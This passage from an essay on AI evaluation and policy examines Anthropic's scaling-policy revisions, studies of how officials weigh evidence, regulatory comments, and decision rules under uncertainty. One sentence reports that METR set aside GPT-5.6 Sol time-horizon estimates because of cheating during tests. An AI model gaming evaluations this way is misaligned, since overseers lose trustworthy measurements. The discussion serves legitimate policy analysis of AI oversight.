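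The earlier threshold for attacks by insiders was a success rate of 10%. If police records showed one attempt every four years instead of one a year, officials could reasonably raise the threshold to 40%. But they would be evading it if they raised it to 15% because a model had scored 12% and its filter was behind schedule. Officials can test a reason by asking whether they would also have changed the threshold for that reason if the model had scored 8%. They would still have raised it because of the police records, but not because of the delayed filter.

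Anthropic's changelog contains less obvious cases. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. The lesson is plausible, and outsiders could check whether the tests improved. But a longer interval needs a larger safety margin, and the same update replaced a fixed sixfold margin with a more general requirement.

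In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The timing was convenient for the company, but its reason concerned the danger. The biological threat it feared involved large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and it argued that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. A security expert could dispute that argument without knowing anyone's motives.

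The February 2026 rewrite is harder to classify because Anthropic mostly changed its response to danger rather than its view of where danger begins. It still recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry at its capability thresholds. It says it learned that governments had not acted and that it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Those are real discoveries, but they give no reason to think the models are safer than the company had believed.

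A good record would let outsiders distinguish these cases.

| What the record should contain | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The old and new wording, with dates | Whether the limit became looser |
| When decision-makers first saw results near the limit | Whether they changed it in response |
| The evidence behind the change | Whether it concerns the danger or the cost of complying |
| Recent results judged by the old limit | Whether the change reversed a decision |
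| What would lead the company to restore the limit | Whether the change could ever go the other way |

Anthropic does fairly well on the first item, since it publishes each version and gives reasons for many earlier changes in its changelog. For the largest revision, the changelog has only two sentences and a link to a blog post. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for why it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons. The company also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, leaving only the higher one for doubling the pace of progress. That change would be much easier to judge if the company kept reporting whether its models meet the old threshold.

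Such a record matters more when revisions are frequent. By 8 July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4. It has said that it will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious merely because it can't meet them. Outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise only if they can see the reasons and results.

### The result came too late

Anthropic gives an example of a late result. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was, but more powerful models were available by the time the study finished. The results were ambiguous even for the older models, and less informative about the new ones.

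A decision rule can specify how long a result stays valid, which helps when researchers can't work faster. For example, a committee could agree that evidence of large uplift applies to every later model from the same developer, while evidence of small uplift expires when a significantly more capable model appears. The committee would then know before paying for the trial that a reassuring result might be useful for only a few months.

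### Nobody had both the power and a reason to act

Anthropic hoped that governments would respond when models reached dangerous thresholds. It had reason to want industry-wide safeguards but could not impose them on its competitors. The American government had the power to do so, but by the company's account it was prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth, and safety efforts had made little progress at the federal level. A more precise test of Anthropic's models would not have given the company that power or changed the government's priorities.

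The Indian immunisation study had the same problem. Its results were striking, but they reached nobody who was waiting to use them. If evaluators learn beforehand that the decision-maker would not act on any result, they can look for someone else with a decision to make.

### Other evidence weighed more

Setting a result aside can be the right choice. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how cheating was treated that METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend instead. Officials also weigh test results against other information, and researchers have measured how officials make some of these tradeoffs.

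Vivalt, Coville and Kc (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked people in international development to choose between pairs of hypothetical programmes for raising enrolment rates. Each programme came with a study that had found an increase of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. The programmes also differed in their study's method, location and confidence interval width, and in whether a local expert recommended them. The researchers could use these choices to work out how much estimated impact people would give up for each feature.

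The latest table, from Vivalt (2025) in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, covers 156 people at five workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The policymakers were government officials, and the practitioners were mostly bank staff.

| Feature of the programme | Points policymakers would give up | Points practitioners would give up |
|---|---|---|
| A local expert recommends it | 5.0 | 2.0 |
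| The study comes from the same country, not another region | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| The study is an experiment, not observational | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| The interval is ±1 point instead of ±10 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

A recommendation was worth five points to policymakers, about as much as the entire effect of a typical cash transfer programme on enrolment. In an earlier draft, Vivalt and colleagues noted that the median effect across 36 such programmes was 5.1 points.

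However, the policymakers' figure is imprecise. Its standard error is 2.84, so its 95% interval is about −0.6 to 10.6, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The figure for everyone together is 3.1, with an interval of about 0.7 to 5.5. The study also can't show that policymakers trust a local expert more than a rigorous method, because they would give up about as much for an experiment, although that estimate is even less certain. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers thought this would make people choose less carefully and make the estimates too small.

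Preferring local evidence may be reasonable. Vivalt reports that researchers who use the average result for one type of programme to predict another study's result get even the direction right only about 60% of the time. A local expert may know why a programme would fail in a particular district. Vivalt's *How much do policymakers and policy practitioners weigh context and local expertise* advises researchers to work as close to the target setting as possible and stay in touch with local experts. For an AI test, the setting might be a hospital's own records system and the expert its head of security.

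American officials seem to care much less about how a study was done than about the size of the effect it found. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed pairs of made-up programmes in housing, criminal justice and employee wellbeing to 1,713 local government employees. The employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Using a randomised experiment rather than focus groups added only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Favourable rather than unfavourable politics added 8.9 points.

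Officials also rated studies with large effects as more trustworthy, even when the studies were otherwise the same. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points. An evaluator could exploit this by saying that a model "doubles" a risk that went from 0.1% to 0.2%, so a decision rule should fix the units in advance. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and respondents leaned heavily Democratic, so the exact figures may not hold for officials in general.

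Evidence from Brazil is more encouraging. According to *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), mayors would pay more for studies with large samples. When researchers told them about good evidence for a cheap, simple policy, their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it. The mayors had the power to act and an option that cost little. Many officials who read AI evaluations lack these advantages.

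### What evidence reaches AI regulators?

American federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies.

In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. About 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, so commenters were not waiting for papers to pass peer review and be published.

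A small number of organisations supplied much of the evidence about their own work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to an organisation's own material. Businesses were not unusual in how often they did this. (One passage in the paper's discussion claims that businesses refer to their own research most often, but its own table gives universities the highest rate by far.)

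Citing more evidence doesn't necessarily bring more influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which businesses and other well-resourced commenters had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to help their rules survive court challenges.

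Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect on AI rules because many of the proposals have not yet led to any. They also didn't examine how commenters used the sources they cited. A long and varied list of sources can still support a single policy, so the paper's description of civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen regulators' options is speculative.

### Can evaluations make inaction normal?

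Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that results without consequences can do lasting damage. Evaluators publish a worrying finding, no law requires anyone to respond, the developer releases the model, and no obvious disaster follows. After this happens enough times, people get used to ignoring such findings. When evaluators later ask for a release to be stopped, opponents can reply that the evaluators were worried last time too.

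Leicht argues that if today's results indicate serious danger, evaluators should campaign to stop the releases. But if the results only show where the technology is heading, he says, presenting them dramatically uses up credibility that evaluators will need later. He proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluators, attach a recommendation to each set of results, ranging from "don't release" to "release without limits". Readers should also learn whether the finding concerns the current model or the longer trend.

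Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was current, and results have had more consequences since then. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out danger, and OpenAI cancelled a flagship release after poor alignment results. The European Commission can now restrict a model, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework, but neither law requires a developer to reach a particular score before release.

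An evaluation has served its purpose when a model passes and the developer releases it, so Leicht's argument applies only to alarming results that got no response. He doesn't count those results or show that officials have become less responsive. Repeated tests might make officials more responsive by revealing a trend. The AI Security Institute found that models went from completing fewer than two steps of a simulated attack to completing 22, and that series is more persuasive than any one score would have been. If evaluators stopped testing until a binding rule existed, officials would have little evidence to use in writing one.

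His remedy is worth adopting even if the damage is not as bad as he fears. The main objection is that a recommendation depends on the loss ratio, which evaluators have no special authority to choose. They can avoid choosing it by reporting the ratio at which their recommendation would change.

### Should regulators wait for stronger evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much proof before regulating can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. They compare current calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when similar language helped industries play down urgency and delay regulation. They think governments should first adopt rules that help people find and study AI risks, and propose 15 goals for these rules.

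The history shows that people can use demands for evidence to stall, but not that everyone who demands evidence is stalling. Because businesses cite so little evidence themselves, Tran and colleagues suspect that AI companies' calls for it may be a delay tactic. Their data can't settle this, because they didn't record which commenters called for evidence.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote for the state's governor in 2025, accepts evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as well as from harm that has already happened. The experts point out that people could predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. On this view, a well-designed safety test can justify regulation before anyone has been hurt.

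The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI develops faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

Both dangers can go into the same calculation. Suppose a study will take a year, and a safeguard would cost $50 million over that year. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and if it is, a year without protection would cause an expected $2 billion of harm. The expected harm from waiting unprotected is then $200 million, so a safeguard that was certain to work would be worth adopting during the study. A safeguard with only a 20% chance of working would prevent an expected $40 million of harm, which is less than it costs. Officials should adopt the safeguard if the chance that the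 danger is real, multiplied by the chance that the safeguard works, is above 2.5% ($50 million divided by $2 billion).

This assumes that the safeguard ends when the study does. If officials could not easily withdraw it, they would have to count its cost for many more years. An expiry date therefore makes early action easier to justify.

### What if no clear result arrives?

A decision rule fixed in advance can help with the dilemma only if it also covers the case where the evidence is still unclear at the deadline. Otherwise, an unclear result usually leaves the existing policy in place, even if nobody argued that it was the best choice.

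The provision also affects whether developers want the study to succeed. If a safeguard lapses unless a study proves danger, a developer that dislikes the safeguard gains from delay and confusion, but if it stays until a study shows that the model is acceptable, the same developer has good reason to provide access and help the researchers finish. However, some questions may never get a clear answer, so the second rule could restrict a harmless model indefinitely. To prevent this, the rule could let officials renew the safeguard once, for example, and then require them to decide and publish their reasons.

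People will still argue about what should happen when the evidence is unclear, because the answer depends largely on who should bear the risk. But they will at least have that argument before anyone knows which side the result favours.

Anthropic's experience shows the limits of such a rule. Its old policy required stricter safeguards when the evidence was unclear, and for Claude Opus 4 the company had them ready at launch, at a cost it could afford. At higher levels, the same approach would have required safeguards that Anthropic doubted it could build alone, or a pause it was unwilling to make while competitors continued. Before relying on a rule, whoever writes it should therefore ask the decision-maker whether they could carry out the required response and what they would have to give up to do so.
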